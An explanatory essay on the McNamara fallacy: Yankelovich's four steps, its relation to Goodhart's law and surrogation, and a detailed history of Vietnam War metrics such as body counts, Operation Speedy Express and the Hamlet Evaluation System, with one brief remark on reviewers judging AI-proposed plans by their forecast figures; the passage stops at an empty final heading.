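# The McNamara fallacy: disregarding what cannot be measured

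## What is the McNamara fallacy?

The McNamara fallacy is the error of basing a decision only on what one has measured and treating everything else as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense during much of the Vietnam War, and some writers call it the quantitative fallacy. Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who ran a market research business, described it in 1971 as a progression of four steps. People who commit the fallacy overlook unmeasured goods, which are things of value for which the decision at hand uses no number, whether or not anyone could find one.

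### The four steps

The first step Yankelovich describes is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which he calls "okay as far as it goes". The second is to disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, which he calls "artificial and misleading". The third is to presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important, which he calls blindness. The fourth is to say that it doesn't exist, which he calls suicide.

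Buying a bicycle shows how the steps differ. In *The McNamara Fallacy*, an issue of an illustrated newsletter, Jono points out that weight is one of the easiest things to measure about a bicycle, while handling, reliability and maintenance also matter but are much harder to compare. Suppose a buyer weighs six bicycles and writes down the results. That is step one, and there is nothing wrong with it, since most people would prefer a lighter bicycle, other things being equal.

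In step two, the buyer either leaves handling off the sheet or fills in made-up scores. Giving every bicycle 5 out of 10 looks more thorough than leaving handling off, but it has the same effect, because adding the same number to every row doesn't change the order of the rows. If the buyer guesses a different score for each of the six bicycles, those guesses may well decide the purchase, and they will look as reliable as the weights beside them. Leaving handling out gives the right answer only if the bicycles handle about equally well, or if the differences in handling are too small to outweigh the differences in weight. The buyer has no evidence for either, but may still know that at this stage.

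In step three, after an afternoon with the sheet, the buyer comes to believe that handling can't make much difference. A bad test ride could still change the buyer's mind. By step four it couldn't, because the buyer now thinks handling is only something salespeople talk about, and blames nerves for a wobble on a fast descent.

The step at which the error begins is less obvious. A buyer can leave handling off the sheet without making a mistake, provided they ride all six bicycles before paying. If they simply order the lightest, they have treated handling as worthless, whatever they would say about it. Yankelovich's printed definition, which Jono reproduces, covers this second case. It describes people who face a complex problem and measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because they find the other parts difficult or because they assume those parts are minor or unreal. People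 can therefore commit the fallacy without holding the rather silly belief in step four, so long as the unmeasured good never affects their choice. Yankelovich thought it a short and fatal step from admitting that a problem has intangibles to saying "Let's measure what we can and forget about the intangibles."

### Where the name came from

McNamara relied on figures from early in his career. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces this to the influence of Charles "Tex" Thornton, who was bringing statistical control to the management of the US Army Air Corps. McNamara was an instructor at Harvard Business School when he joined Thornton's team in the spring of 1942. Ford hired him and nine other members of the team as a group in 1946, and in 1960 he became the company's first president from outside the Ford family. According to Invention & Technology's *The Outsider*, his ignorance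 of actual automobiles is still a legend in Detroit. He had been president for about five weeks when John F. Kennedy asked him to run the Pentagon, where he stayed from 1961 to 1968. He later led the World Bank. *Leadership lessons untold*, a history of his time there, notes that his critics apply the phrase "management by numbers" to his whole career.

Yankelovich introduced the fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech about marketing that he gave to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. The date fits an independent record of Zornow's address to the same club on the same day, *The Meaning of Marketing* (Zornow, 1971). A version of Yankelovich's argument appeared in the trade magazine *Sales Management* on 15 November as "Interpreting the New Life Styles". Later writers often credit the four steps to *Corporate Priorities*, a 1972 study, but the speech came a year earlier.

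Accounts differ on whether Yankelovich was thinking of Ford or of Vietnam, though many people now assume Vietnam. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, a paper on clearing mines and booby traps, ties the coining of the term to faulty military metrics such as the body count, the reported number of enemy dead. In October 1971, American troops were still in Vietnam, and Saigon did not fall until April 1975, so Yankelovich could not have been explaining how America lost the war, as some retellings claim.

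The *Sales Management* article describes a full example of the fallacy at Ford, unrelated to war. Yankelovich had worked with the company in McNamara's time and had given it research on small cars, which included statistics, such as buyer demographics, and findings about what small cars meant to people. According to Jono's account of the article, Ford kept the statistics in its assessment and discarded the findings about meaning, although the statistics were less significant.

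Yankelovich argued from a car company's market research, and Vietnam was at most an association that his audience may have made. He said in the speech that both business and government had justly celebrated McNamara's method, and that the fallacy threatened "many aspects of American life, including marketing". Few listeners in 1971 could have heard McNamara's name next to the word "government" without thinking of the war. Yankelovich also said that he meant no disrespect to McNamara, whom he called "a brilliant and dedicated man".

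The idea is slightly older than the name. In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the American historian David Hackett Fischer described a "quantitative fallacy", the habit of treating facts as important in proportion to how easily they can be counted. He was writing about how historians choose evidence, not how managers make decisions. Yankelovich's version became widely known more than twenty years later. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits this to Charles Handy, an Anglo-Irish writer on management, whose book *The Empty Raincoat* came out in 1994.

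The phrase has become especially popular in medicine. O'Mahony (2017) applied it to hospital mortality data, targets in Britain's National Health Service and quality assurance, and summed it up as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important". This describes the third step fairly but omits the second, disregarding what cannot easily be measured. Most of the damage can happen at that step, even if nobody believes that what cannot be measured is unimportant.

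### Three ways to go unmeasured

People who complain that a decision ignored what can't be measured may be describing any of three situations, each with a different remedy.

Sometimes a thing goes unmeasured because nobody has tried to measure it. Jono mentions the home-cooked meal, which gross domestic product leaves out because no money changes hands. A statistician can ask households how many hours they spend cooking and price those hours at a cook's wage, and national statistical offices have made similar estimates for years. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes on measurement in business, thinks that most supposed intangibles can be measured too. In *The Challenge of Intangibles* he argues that people can measure anything they can observe, because a measurement, however fuzzy, only has to add to what they knew.

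Yankelovich, who named the McNamara fallacy, objected to how people treated what they could not measure, not to measurement itself. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech he gave to the same Sales Executives Club, perhaps the same speech, in which he put a percentage on something as intangible as public confidence. He reported that confidence in the ability of business to balance profit with service had fallen to 29 per cent in 1970, from an average of 56 per cent in the years up to 1969.

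In other cases, a measure exists but is poor. Nutrition researchers often ask people what they eat. *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), a paper on why measurement systems fail, cites their answers as an example of data that are easy to collect but inaccurate and easy for respondents to falsify. Another of its examples is the h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed as a summary of a scientist's contribution to research. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The paper argues that the choice of this metric depended heavily on what a citation database happened to make available.

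Both figures are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for something that matters but is harder to measure. Whatever a proxy misses goes unmeasured, just as handling did. The h-index, for example, doesn't reflect whether a scientist talked a student out of a hopeless project or caught a serious error in someone else's manuscript. This gap is also harder to notice than an empty column, because there is a number in its place.

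People disagree about whether some goods are impossible to represent with a number. Barnett and Cahill (2007) argue in *Measure Less, Succeed More* that some of what organisations value is "truly intangible", and that trying to measure it puts undue stress on the organisation and harms the thing itself. The claim about harm is easier to accept. Someone who kept a running tally of favours would probably spoil a friendship, even if the tally were accurate. But an accurate tally is still a measurement, so the example does not support the other claim, that measurement is impossible.

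A better argument for that claim looks at how people use numbers to make decisions. On Hubbard's definition, a number only has to carry some information to count as a measurement, so a staff survey about respect qualifies. But people who decide by numbers usually add them up, letting a gain in one offset a loss in another. The survey may show an employer which departments have a problem. It doesn't show how large a gain would justify humiliating one employee, and many people would say that no gain could. If they are right, respect can be measured in Hubbard's sense, but no number can represent it in the total. That seems the most defensible meaning of "unmeasurable", and it is narrower than the everyday one.

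The problem with the home-cooked meal, then, can be solved by counting, and the problem with the food diary by finding a better instrument. But if no number could represent a good, further counting only repeats Yankelovich's second step of giving it an arbitrary value. People have to keep such a good in the decision by some other means, for instance by ruling out certain options before they add anything up.

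### Goodhart's law and surrogation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is often mentioned alongside the McNamara fallacy. It says that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim at it. Suppose the makers of the six bicycles learn that customers shop by weight, and begin to quote weights without the pedals. The listed weights are now misleading because the makers had a reason to distort them. The McNamara fallacy can occur even when nobody has such a reason. A buyer with an accurate scale, dealing with makers who have never thought about how people compare bicycles, still goes wrong by forgetting about handling.

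In organisations, too, the McNamara fallacy and gaming can each occur without the other. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, contrasts a police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its squad cars with managers who use figures to reward and punish. The police are using measurement for diagnosis, while the managers give staff a reason to push up the numbers in ways that work against the organisation's purpose. Even without gaming, the squad cars might go to the wrong streets if the department forgot that residents of some districts rarely report crimes, or that fear of going out after dark produces no reports. Managers who reward and punish may know what their figures leave out and still find that gaming has corrupted them.

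*Building less-flawed metrics* gives four broad causes of failure. Suitable data may be hard to find, the measure may track the goal imperfectly, people may misuse that imperfect link in a way that creates perverse incentives, or they may be confused about the goal. Goodhart's law, in the sense used here, belongs with the perverse incentives. The McNamara fallacy is closest to the trouble with data, about which the paper says that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important". One error can lead to the other. For example, a maker who thins the tubing to win on weight makes the bicycle weaker, because no customer had written down strength as a requirement.

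Surrogation means coming to treat a measure as if it were the thing it represents, and researchers have produced it in experiments. A bicycle buyer who once thought that lighter bicycles tend to be better might come to take "better" to mean "lighter". Surrogation involves only one measure and the thing it represents, so it can happen without the McNamara fallacy. A head teacher might mistake test scores for learning but still care about playground friendships and protect time for them. The McNamara fallacy also happens without surrogation. Many buyers know that a bicycle's weight is not the same as its quality, but ignore handling because they can't measure it.

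Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. Kelleher, writing for dentists, applies the term whenever someone measures something unimportant and wrongly claims it is a valid surrogate for something important. That describes a bad proxy, which a clinic could fix by choosing a better one. A clinic that has left something out altogether could improve every figure it collects and still not notice the omission.

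The question arises for AI because a system can propose a plan that the people responsible for it cannot understand. The planner is the system that proposes the plan, and the reviewer is the person or body that must approve or reject it before anyone carries it out. A reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning can still read the forecast figures that come with it, and may have little else to judge the plan by.

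## What did American forces count in Vietnam, and what did the counts leave out?

American forces in Vietnam counted enemy dead, captured weapons, enemy soldiers still in the field and hamlets under government control, among other things. They were trying to keep the government of South Vietnam in power against the guerrillas of the National Liberation Front (NLF), whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, and the regular army of North Vietnam. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) reports that more than 180 measures reached the American headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), which General William Westmoreland led from 1964 to 1968.

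### A war without front lines

In the Second World War, a general could usually see on a map whether his army was winning. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a doctoral study of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, starts with the Normandy landings in June 1944. Eight Allied divisions were ashore by the end of the first day, Carentan fell on 12 June and Cherbourg on 27 June. When the advance stalled in July, the Allies measured progress by the number of hedgerows they took. They also counted the Germans they killed and captured, but they could check that count against the map, since an army that was really destroying its enemy would eventually advance.

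Territory was a much less useful measure of progress in Vietnam, so commanders needed something else to count. There were no clear front lines, and taking ground didn't show that anyone was winning. As Askonas points out, a Viet Cong unit that had suffered terrible losses could wait until most of the Americans had left and then carry on as before.

The historian Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks it was perhaps inevitable that American forces would turn to statistics. McNamara may have pushed them further than they would otherwise have gone. He was eager for briefings full of figures and remembered the figures startlingly well. But the briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left the Pentagon, so it isn't clear that the army would have counted much less without him.

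The Americans and their allies found it easiest to count their own efforts accurately, such as the number of fortified hamlets they had built or the quantity of goods they had handed out. Neither figure showed whether the government was gaining on the guerrillas. Some of these counts also made the work worse. In 1964, American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began judging coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month for weapons. In Moïse's account, a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols recalled that crews went where fishing boats were packed together, because they could search many quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the NLF.

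Artillery fire could be just as detached from its purpose. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reprints a story from Kinnard, a brigadier general who arrived in May 1969 to command the artillery of a large American force. He asked to meet the person who chose the "intelligence targets" on his map. A first lieutenant came and showed him how he picked points at random in the areas where the rules allowed firing at night. A count of the targets or shells would not have shown that the targets were random.

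### Attrition and the crossover point

The US government never let the army launch a large-scale ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. The generals therefore placed much of their hope in attrition, which meant wearing down enemy forces in South Vietnam until the enemy's leaders saw no chance of victory and gave up.

In February 1966, at a presidential summit in Honolulu, McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, gave Westmoreland goals for the year. He was to increase the share of South Vietnamese people living in secure areas, deny the Viet Cong more of their bases, and pacify high-priority places by replacing the guerrillas' organisation with the government's. He was also to inflict losses on the enemy "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". According to Daddis, Westmoreland treated these goals as a sequence that began with attrition.

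The goal of attrition was to reach the crossover point, at which enemy losses would exceed the enemy's ability to replace them. An army that can add 7,000 soldiers a month, for example, shrinks only if it loses more than 7,000 a month. American forces could try to push losses above that level, but North Vietnam could raise the level by sending more men, as could the NLF by recruiting more villagers.

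MACV needed an estimate of enemy strength to tell whether the enemy was shrinking. Its report for January 1966 gave 79,600 regular combat troops, which Moïse considers too low but closer to reliable than any earlier figure. The same report listed 103,573 "irregulars", meaning village guerrillas and part-time militia, and 39,175 "political" personnel, who ran the Communist Party and the areas under NLF control. MACV kept the political figure unchanged until October 1967, and in that time it revised the irregular figure only once, raising it to 112,760 in May 1966. Moïse says the study behind the irregular and political figures was so slight that they hardly deserve to be called guesses. Officers had to fill in a box and put an arbitrary number in it, which is the second step Yankelovich described.

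The categories could also change. The total in the September 1967 summary was 295,840. In October, MACV significantly raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops, but the total fell to 235,852 because the command had stopped including militias and political personnel.

Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows what the attrition goal meant in practice. Westmoreland wanted to destroy the Viet Cong's 9th Division, which operated north-west of Saigon near the Cambodian border. By the end of November, eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions had taken part, and aircraft had dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. On 6 November alone the Americans inflicted 170 casualties, while one of their own men was killed and 23 were wounded. Major General William DePuy, who had taken control of the fighting, was extremely satisfied with the results. But Daddis argues that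 while the Americans searched for enemy formations, they overlooked how much of the Viet Cong's power came from its political organisation in the villages.

### How a body count reached headquarters

Whoever was nearest to the dead made the first body count, which after an infantry fight was usually a platoon. Askonas describes the platoons' counting as haphazard. The enemy might have carried off some of the bodies, or the fighting might still make it too dangerous to search for them. Troops could seldom inspect a target after shelling or bombing. Helicopter crews sometimes reported kills from the air.

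An officer then reported a number by radio. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, led a battalion in Vietnam and described the calls he received after a battle. When he said he didn't know the body count, the caller told him to make one up because they had to report something. Eventually he would say 250 so that the caller would stop pressing him. Moïse quotes Schwarzkopf as saying that he and other officers "all knew that we had lied about body count".

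These officers had good reason to lie. MACV pressed unit commanders for high counts, and a commander who didn't report them hurt his chances of promotion. Officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, which Askonas thinks was far too short to build local government or win support for it. The body count was the one result a commander could reliably change before his superiors evaluated him. An anonymous Vietnam veteran, whom the Army's acting general counsel asked for a private assessment in 1970, noted that leave, rest periods and decorations could also be tied to body counts. The veteran thought that the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible".

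Officers could raise the body count by inventing bodies, as Schwarzkopf did, counting the same body twice, or including civilians who had died in the crossfire. They could also raise it by sending their men on unnecessary missions, which produced real bodies but put the men at risk.

At headquarters, MACV adjusted the number upwards. It assumed that for every hundred known enemy dead, another 28 would die of their wounds after leaving the battlefield or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it was adding 35. At that rate, Schwarzkopf's invented 250 would have become about 338 enemy losses, a figure that looks precise. The adjustment was reasonable in principle, since battles do leave people disabled, but it multiplied any errors in the reported counts. The totals for the whole war may not have been far wrong, because many enemy soldiers died where no American could count them.

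By 1974 Kinnard, the artillery general, had become a professor of political science, and he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Jones, in *Post-War Truth Telling*, an article for the US Army War College, reports that 64 per cent, or about 111 generals, completed it. Of those, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American death, a misleading way to estimate progress.

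Kinnard published the results and the generals' comments in *The War Managers* in 1977. One general called the scale of false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". Another wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. A third shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

The survey doesn't show how large the inflation was, and the 36 per cent who didn't reply may have held different views. Still, the generals' admission is easier to believe because it reflected badly on an army they had helped to run. Some had never cared for the measure, and a commander with enough confidence could resist the heavy pressure from above. HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot".

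Many of the generals were also unsure what they had been measuring progress towards. In the same survey, 68 per cent said the war's objectives had been less clear than they might have been, or "rather fuzzy". They disagreed about "search and destroy", the tactic that body counts were supposed to assess, with 38 per cent calling it sound, 26 per cent sound only at first, and 32 per cent unsound.

### Operation Speedy Express

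Captured weapons provided a rough check on body counts, because soldiers had to hand the weapons in. The gap between weapons captured and deaths reported was especially wide in Operation Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. It captured 748 weapons, or one for about every fifteen people it said it had killed.

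The Army offered two explanations. A Ninth Division officer said the guerrillas had died before they could reach their weapons, and a spokesman for the American command said many guerrillas had none. In *Pacification's Deadly Price*, the *Newsweek* reporter Kevin Buckley (1972) rejects both, citing overwhelming evidence that virtually all the Viet Cong were well armed. He concludes that many of the dead were unarmed civilians. An American official with long experience in the delta told him that at least 5,000 of the 10,899 dead were probably noncombatants. The US Army's Inspector General later estimated that the operation caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

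The official's estimate was a judgement, since nobody had counted civilian bodies. Buckley's better evidence came from the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the capital of Kien Hoa province, where much of the fighting took place. During the operation its staff treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds and recorded that American fire had wounded 1,431 of them. In March 1969, when the division reported its highest monthly body count, the hospital admitted 25 people wounded by the Viet Cong and 343 wounded by the American side. These records don't establish how many civilians died, but they show that American fire was hitting large numbers of them, and the hospital served only a small part of the delta.

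A soldier in the division had already told the Army much the same. In May 1970 he wrote to Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff, and he signed a later letter only "Concerned Sergeant". The journalist Nick Turse found the letters in the National Archives and described them in an article published by Type Investigations (2008). The sergeant wrote that helicopter crews would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, then shoot him for running. He also wrote that units explained missing weapons by reporting that bullets had destroyed them or that they had fallen into a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals were dry.

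One incident in the letters shows how the pressure led a commander to get around a rule meant to protect civilians. An artillery observer refused to fire on a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander swore at the company commander over the radio and declared that the unit was in contact with the enemy, which allowed the observer to fire. The sergeant, who was there, wrote that there had been no contact.

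Officers who had served in the division supported parts of this account. Major Edwin Deagle, who had worked for its commander, Major General Julian Ewell, recalled warning Ewell that the pressure on artillery units would kill a lot of civilians. Deagle also found from the division's figures that one of its ten infantry battalions accounted for 40 per cent of the captured weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that guerrillas in general were short of guns, although that battalion may have met better-armed opponents than the others did.

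Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, denied that the emphasis on body counts had led to mass killing, and found it "unbelievable" that soldiers would shoot innocent people to raise a count. MACV said at the time that it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion of the dead were civilians. The Army never really tried to find out. It tentatively identified the sergeant in September 1971, but Turse found no record that investigators had contacted him before senior officials closed the case that month.

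The historians Kulik and Zinoman (2014) argue in *Misrepresenting Atrocities* that Turse's later book, *Kill Anything That Moves*, distorts the war. But the case against the Speedy Express figures does not depend on Turse, because Buckley published the weapons ratio, the hospital records and the official's estimate in 1972.

The operation was a success by the Army's measures. Ewell received a promotion and a larger command. Government troops moved into the ruined countryside, and the share of Kien Hoa under Viet Cong control fell from 45 per cent to 24 per cent. Officials said the campaign had pacified about 120,000 people.

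### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Americans measured pacification separately from enemy losses. For years they had relied on the opinions of South Vietnamese officials, which American advisers reviewed. After visiting Vietnam in October 1966, McNamara asked Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, for something more refined. Officials worked out a kind of report card overnight at CIA headquarters, according to Prados in *The Conundrum of Pacification*. It became the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began operating in 1967.

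American advisers and their South Vietnamese counterparts graded their areas every month on 97 political, economic and security criteria. The Americans also filed separate report cards as a check on Vietnamese optimism. The system used these grades to sort hamlets into six categories. Moïse gives the following totals, where "government" means the Saigon government.

| Category | Situation in the hamlet | January 1967 | January 1970 |
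|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Government has almost eliminated the NLF and provides services well | 156 | 440 |
| B | Government has reasonably secure control, with some NLF presence possible | 1,522 | 5,613 |
| C | As B, but usually with weaker control or services | 3,022 | 3,121 |
| D | NLF has a significant presence at night | 2,347 | 1,471 |
| E | NLF dominates at night, and government programmes have little effect by day | 903 | 96 |
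| VC | NLF has clear control | 3,880 | 599 |
| Total | | 11,830 | 11,340 |

The share of hamlets in categories A, B and C, which represented a reasonable degree of government control, rose from 40 per cent to 81 per cent in three years, but even at the end fewer than 4 per cent were in category A. This was partly because officials pursued what they called "fast-and-thin" pacification, trying to establish at least superficial control in as many hamlets as possible before strengthening it anywhere.

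Two things pushed the ratings upwards. The more important was that the American and Vietnamese officers who could influence the ratings were responsible for the areas being rated, and their careers benefited if those areas seemed to be improving. The Americans' separate report cards could correct for Vietnamese optimism but not American optimism. The other was that the list of hamlets was incomplete. If the NLF controlled a community so completely that the government had no administration there, the government might not recognise it as a hamlet, leaving it out of the VC category. The Americans found and added hundreds of unlisted hamlets during 1967.

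Prados reports that officials had never evaluated roughly a fifth of the villages they listed as secure at the time of the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968. After the offensive, they removed the grades for land reform, transport, public health, literacy and agriculture from their evaluations, and stopped requiring advisers to identify corrupt South Vietnamese officials. A district could now improve its record without addressing the problems that had given many villagers a reason to dislike the government.

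By Moïse's figures, the share of people living in A, B and C areas rose from about 55 per cent in January 1967 to about 90 per cent in January 1970. But the 1970 figures include people in towns and cities as well as hamlets, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Almost everyone had also fled some NLF-controlled areas, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombs and shells. A family that fled to a government-held town could therefore raise the share of people in secure places, whatever it thought of the government.

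Despite these faults, Moïse thinks the hamlet ratings were probably more realistic than either the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. They recorded losses as well as gains. Between January and May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, the number of A, B and C hamlets fell from 5,331 to 4,679. The ratings were a serious attempt to measure control of the countryside, but not what people there wanted.

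### What had no place in the counts

The best-known story about the McNamara fallacy in Vietnam comes from *Why Vietnam Matters*, a 2008 memoir by Rufus Phillips, who had served on Edward Lansdale's mission to South Vietnam in the 1950s. Lansdale was an Air Force general and an expert on guerrilla war. In the early 1960s, the story goes, McNamara showed him a list of statistics for tracking the war's progress. Lansdale told him that it lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people. McNamara wrote it down in pencil and later erased it.

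Phillips published the story more than forty years after the event and was close to Lansdale, so it is weak evidence of what McNamara said or thought. Even if the story is accurate, it fits Yankelovich's second step (disregarding what is hard to measure) better than the fourth (denying that it exists), because McNamara wrote the hard-to-measure factor down.

The loyalty of villagers could be studied, and Askonas includes popular opinion among the subjects on which the Americans collected information. But loyalty had no role in the crossover point, and the hamlet ratings could not reliably reveal it. A quiet hamlet might support the government or might be waiting. Prados points out that after 1968 everyone could see the Americans preparing to leave, which gave the NLF a reason to lie low until they had gone. He thinks it is impossible to tell how much of the recorded improvement was real and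 how much reflected that strategy.

Loyalty also affected enemy numbers, which the killing was supposed to reduce. Trần Ngọc Châu, a South Vietnamese colonel who had largely pacified Kien Hoa some years before Speedy Express, estimated that each killing of a local NLF operative created at least five new committed supporters. His estimate was a rule of thumb and may have been far off. But a killing that produced even two recruits would add one to the body count while moving the enemy further from the crossover point.

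The legitimacy of the Saigon government was even harder to judge from the figures. In late 1954, a CIA officer visiting a provincial capital asked South Vietnam's deputy defence minister how far the government's control extended. The minister replied that it extended to where they were standing while they were there, and would go back to Saigon when they did. More than a decade later, the Americans had detailed figures for the size of the South Vietnamese armed forces, but the total of 643,000 at the end of 1967 included soldiers who did not exist. Commanders kept the names of absent men on their rosters and pocketed their pay. Westmoreland thought these "ghosts" might make up 10 per cent of the force, while John Paul Vann, a senior American adviser, put the figure at 20 per cent.

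Correcting the rosters would have given a more accurate count of soldiers, but it would not have shown how many were willing to fight for the government. Kinnard doubted that such a corrupt state could inspire much enthusiasm in its troops or its people. The army may have looked stronger as it grew, even when its men had little reason to defend the people who were stealing from them.

The enemy's willingness to bear losses mattered most to the strategy of attrition. Askonas argues that Westmoreland's reasoning about the crossover point was flawed less because of the body count than because the Americans vastly underestimated how many casualties their opponents would accept, and how far those opponents could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. MACV could count the dead after a battle, but it could not learn from that count how many more deaths Hanoi would tolerate. In 1968 the communist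 forces kept up very heavy combat from late January to late June despite severe losses, partly because they had far more troops than MACV had estimated and partly because their leaders were prepared to lose them.

The body count had no separate category for civilians, but their deaths still affected the total. When an officer reported a dead farmer as a dead guerrilla, the farmer's death counted as progress. Jeffrey Record, an American adviser in the delta, watched helicopter gunships fire on a herd of water buffalo and the six or seven children tending them. He wrote that the dead boys and the buffalo went into the official count of Viet Cong dead. Another adviser, Louis Janowski, flew on similar missions and reported in 1970 that the crews killed almost at random. He estimated that where 8 per cent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 8 per cent of the people the crews killed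 were Viet Cong too.

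## Did the numbers mislead officials, or did officials ignore them?

As early as October 1963, officials in Washington had figures showing that the Vietnam War was going badly, and McNamara privately decided that it was unwinnable more than two years before he left the Pentagon. The familiar story of the McNamara fallacy, in which the defence secretary trusted a misleading body count and America lost because it never counted what mattered, is only partly true.

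Four faults could have produced the failure in Vietnam. Officials may have left important things out of their figures, which is the McNamara fallacy. People under pressure may have corrupted the figures. The strategy may have rested on a wrong theory of how the enemy would behave. Or officials may have suppressed sound figures because they were unwelcome.

### How wrong were the totals?

Westmoreland's headquarters, MACV, judged the war by more than the body count. Daddis wrote his study partly to correct the belief that it used the body count alone, which he calls an inaccurate simplification. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports also covered air sorties, weapons losses, road security and control of the population, and Askonas describes IBM mainframes in Saigon processing the data day and night. Both think that headquarters had more figures than it could use. Daddis concludes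 that MACV went about "measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". According to him, few people analysed the data for trends, and the command never agreed whether the main threat came from North Vietnamese regulars or from guerrillas.

This means the trouble wasn't simply a reliance on one bad number. Headquarters could still have committed the fallacy, though, because even a large set of measurements can leave out something important that can't be measured.

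The body count may also have been fairly accurate. Moïse argues that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted them, and that the unseen deaths at least roughly balanced the false claims. Askonas estimates, from what historians now know of North Vietnamese casualties, that the American figures were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent.

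Askonas and Moïse disagree about why the total count was roughly accurate. Askonas says the largest share of it came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful than on infantry patrols. Moïse says troops could seldom inspect the places that were shelled or bombed. If Moïse is right, two large errors in the total happened to cancel out.

A total of that kind can be accurate even when many of the reports behind it are false, because the errors can cancel out. Suppose officers in a province report 1,000 enemy dead, of whom 400 are civilians or inventions, while another 400 guerrillas die unseen. Headquarters has the right figure for enemy losses but can't tell from it which battalion is fighting well and which is shooting farmers. The false reports in Operation Speedy Express could therefore have hidden many civilian deaths without much distorting Westmoreland's estimate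 of how many enemy soldiers had died in the war.

### Who started the fighting

American forces could reach the crossover point only if they could raise enemy losses when they chose. In May 1967, analysts in McNamara's own Systems Analysis office examined whether they could. Their classified article, "The Strategy of Attrition", appears in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, a collection of the office's monthly reports edited by Thayer (1975).

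The analysts took 56 firefights from 1966 for which they had detailed accounts, each involving at least a platoon, and sorted them by how they had begun.

| How the fight began | Fights |
|---|---:|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 |
| American unit met a dug-in enemy, to its commander's surprise | 7 |
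| American unit attacked a dug-in enemy that its commander knew about | 3 |
| American unit ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 |
| Total | 56 |

The enemy began 37 of the 56 fights (66 per cent) by attack or ambush. In another seven, American officers advanced on what looked like an easy target and found the enemy prepared, so 79 per cent of the fights involved enemy surprise. Communist troops usually lost those seven fights badly. The analysts took little comfort from this, because such losses might make the troops less willing to stand and fight next time.

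The 56 fights were not a random sample, and writers may be more likely to choose an ambush than a dull patrol. The analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 operations, which listed 9,458 enemy killed or captured. They could establish who had sought the fight for only about a third of these casualties. Of that third, 62 per cent occurred when the enemy had sought it. A separate Army study of different battles found that the enemy started 88 per cent of them. None of this evidence is very strong alone, but all of it suggests that the enemy usually started the fighting.

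The analysts concluded that the enemy was losing men largely because it was choosing to fight. If its losses became unacceptable, it could avoid battle and rely more on mortars, small guerrilla attacks and terrorism. For example, suppose an enemy could add 7,000 soldiers a month but was losing 8,000, with 62 per cent of those losses coming from fights it sought. Halving the number of those fights would cut its losses to about 5,500 a month, and its force would grow again however hard the Americans looked for it.

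In September 1968 the office tested the same idea with casualty rates. If the Americans and their allies held the initiative, deaths on both sides should have risen and fallen with the number of their operations. The analysts found little or no such relationship. Deaths on both sides instead followed the number of enemy attacks, which accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation.

The analysts called the statistics tentative when taken alone. Some of the link between enemy deaths and enemy attacks is also to be expected, because attacks cause deaths. The lack of a link with allied operations is more damaging, because the strategy of attrition depended on one. In July 1968, for example, enemy deaths fell sharply although allied operations continued at a very high level. The analysts also reported that the enemy had enough manpower to continue for at least three more years at the loss rates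 of early 1968, a period that included the Tet Offensive and some of the heaviest combat of the war.

The office circulated these studies within the government in a monthly report, sending about 350 copies of each issue to readers who included White House staff, the CIA and commanders in Saigon. Of 55 recipients who answered a questionnaire in November 1968, 52 said the report was useful, but policy making accounted for only 11 per cent of the uses they listed. Some readers complained that it left "distorted impressions". A notice on its first page said that it did not necessarily reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense.

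Robert Komer, who had run American support for pacification in Vietnam, offered one explanation for the lack of effect. Komer (1972) agreed in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* that the enemy could control its losses by avoiding contact and retreating to sanctuaries. He argued that American forces kept looking for big battles anyway because they had trained and equipped themselves to fight the Russians in Central Europe, and organisations prefer to do more of what they already do. If he was right, an even better study of firefights would probably have been ignored like the others.

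### The memorandum of October 1963
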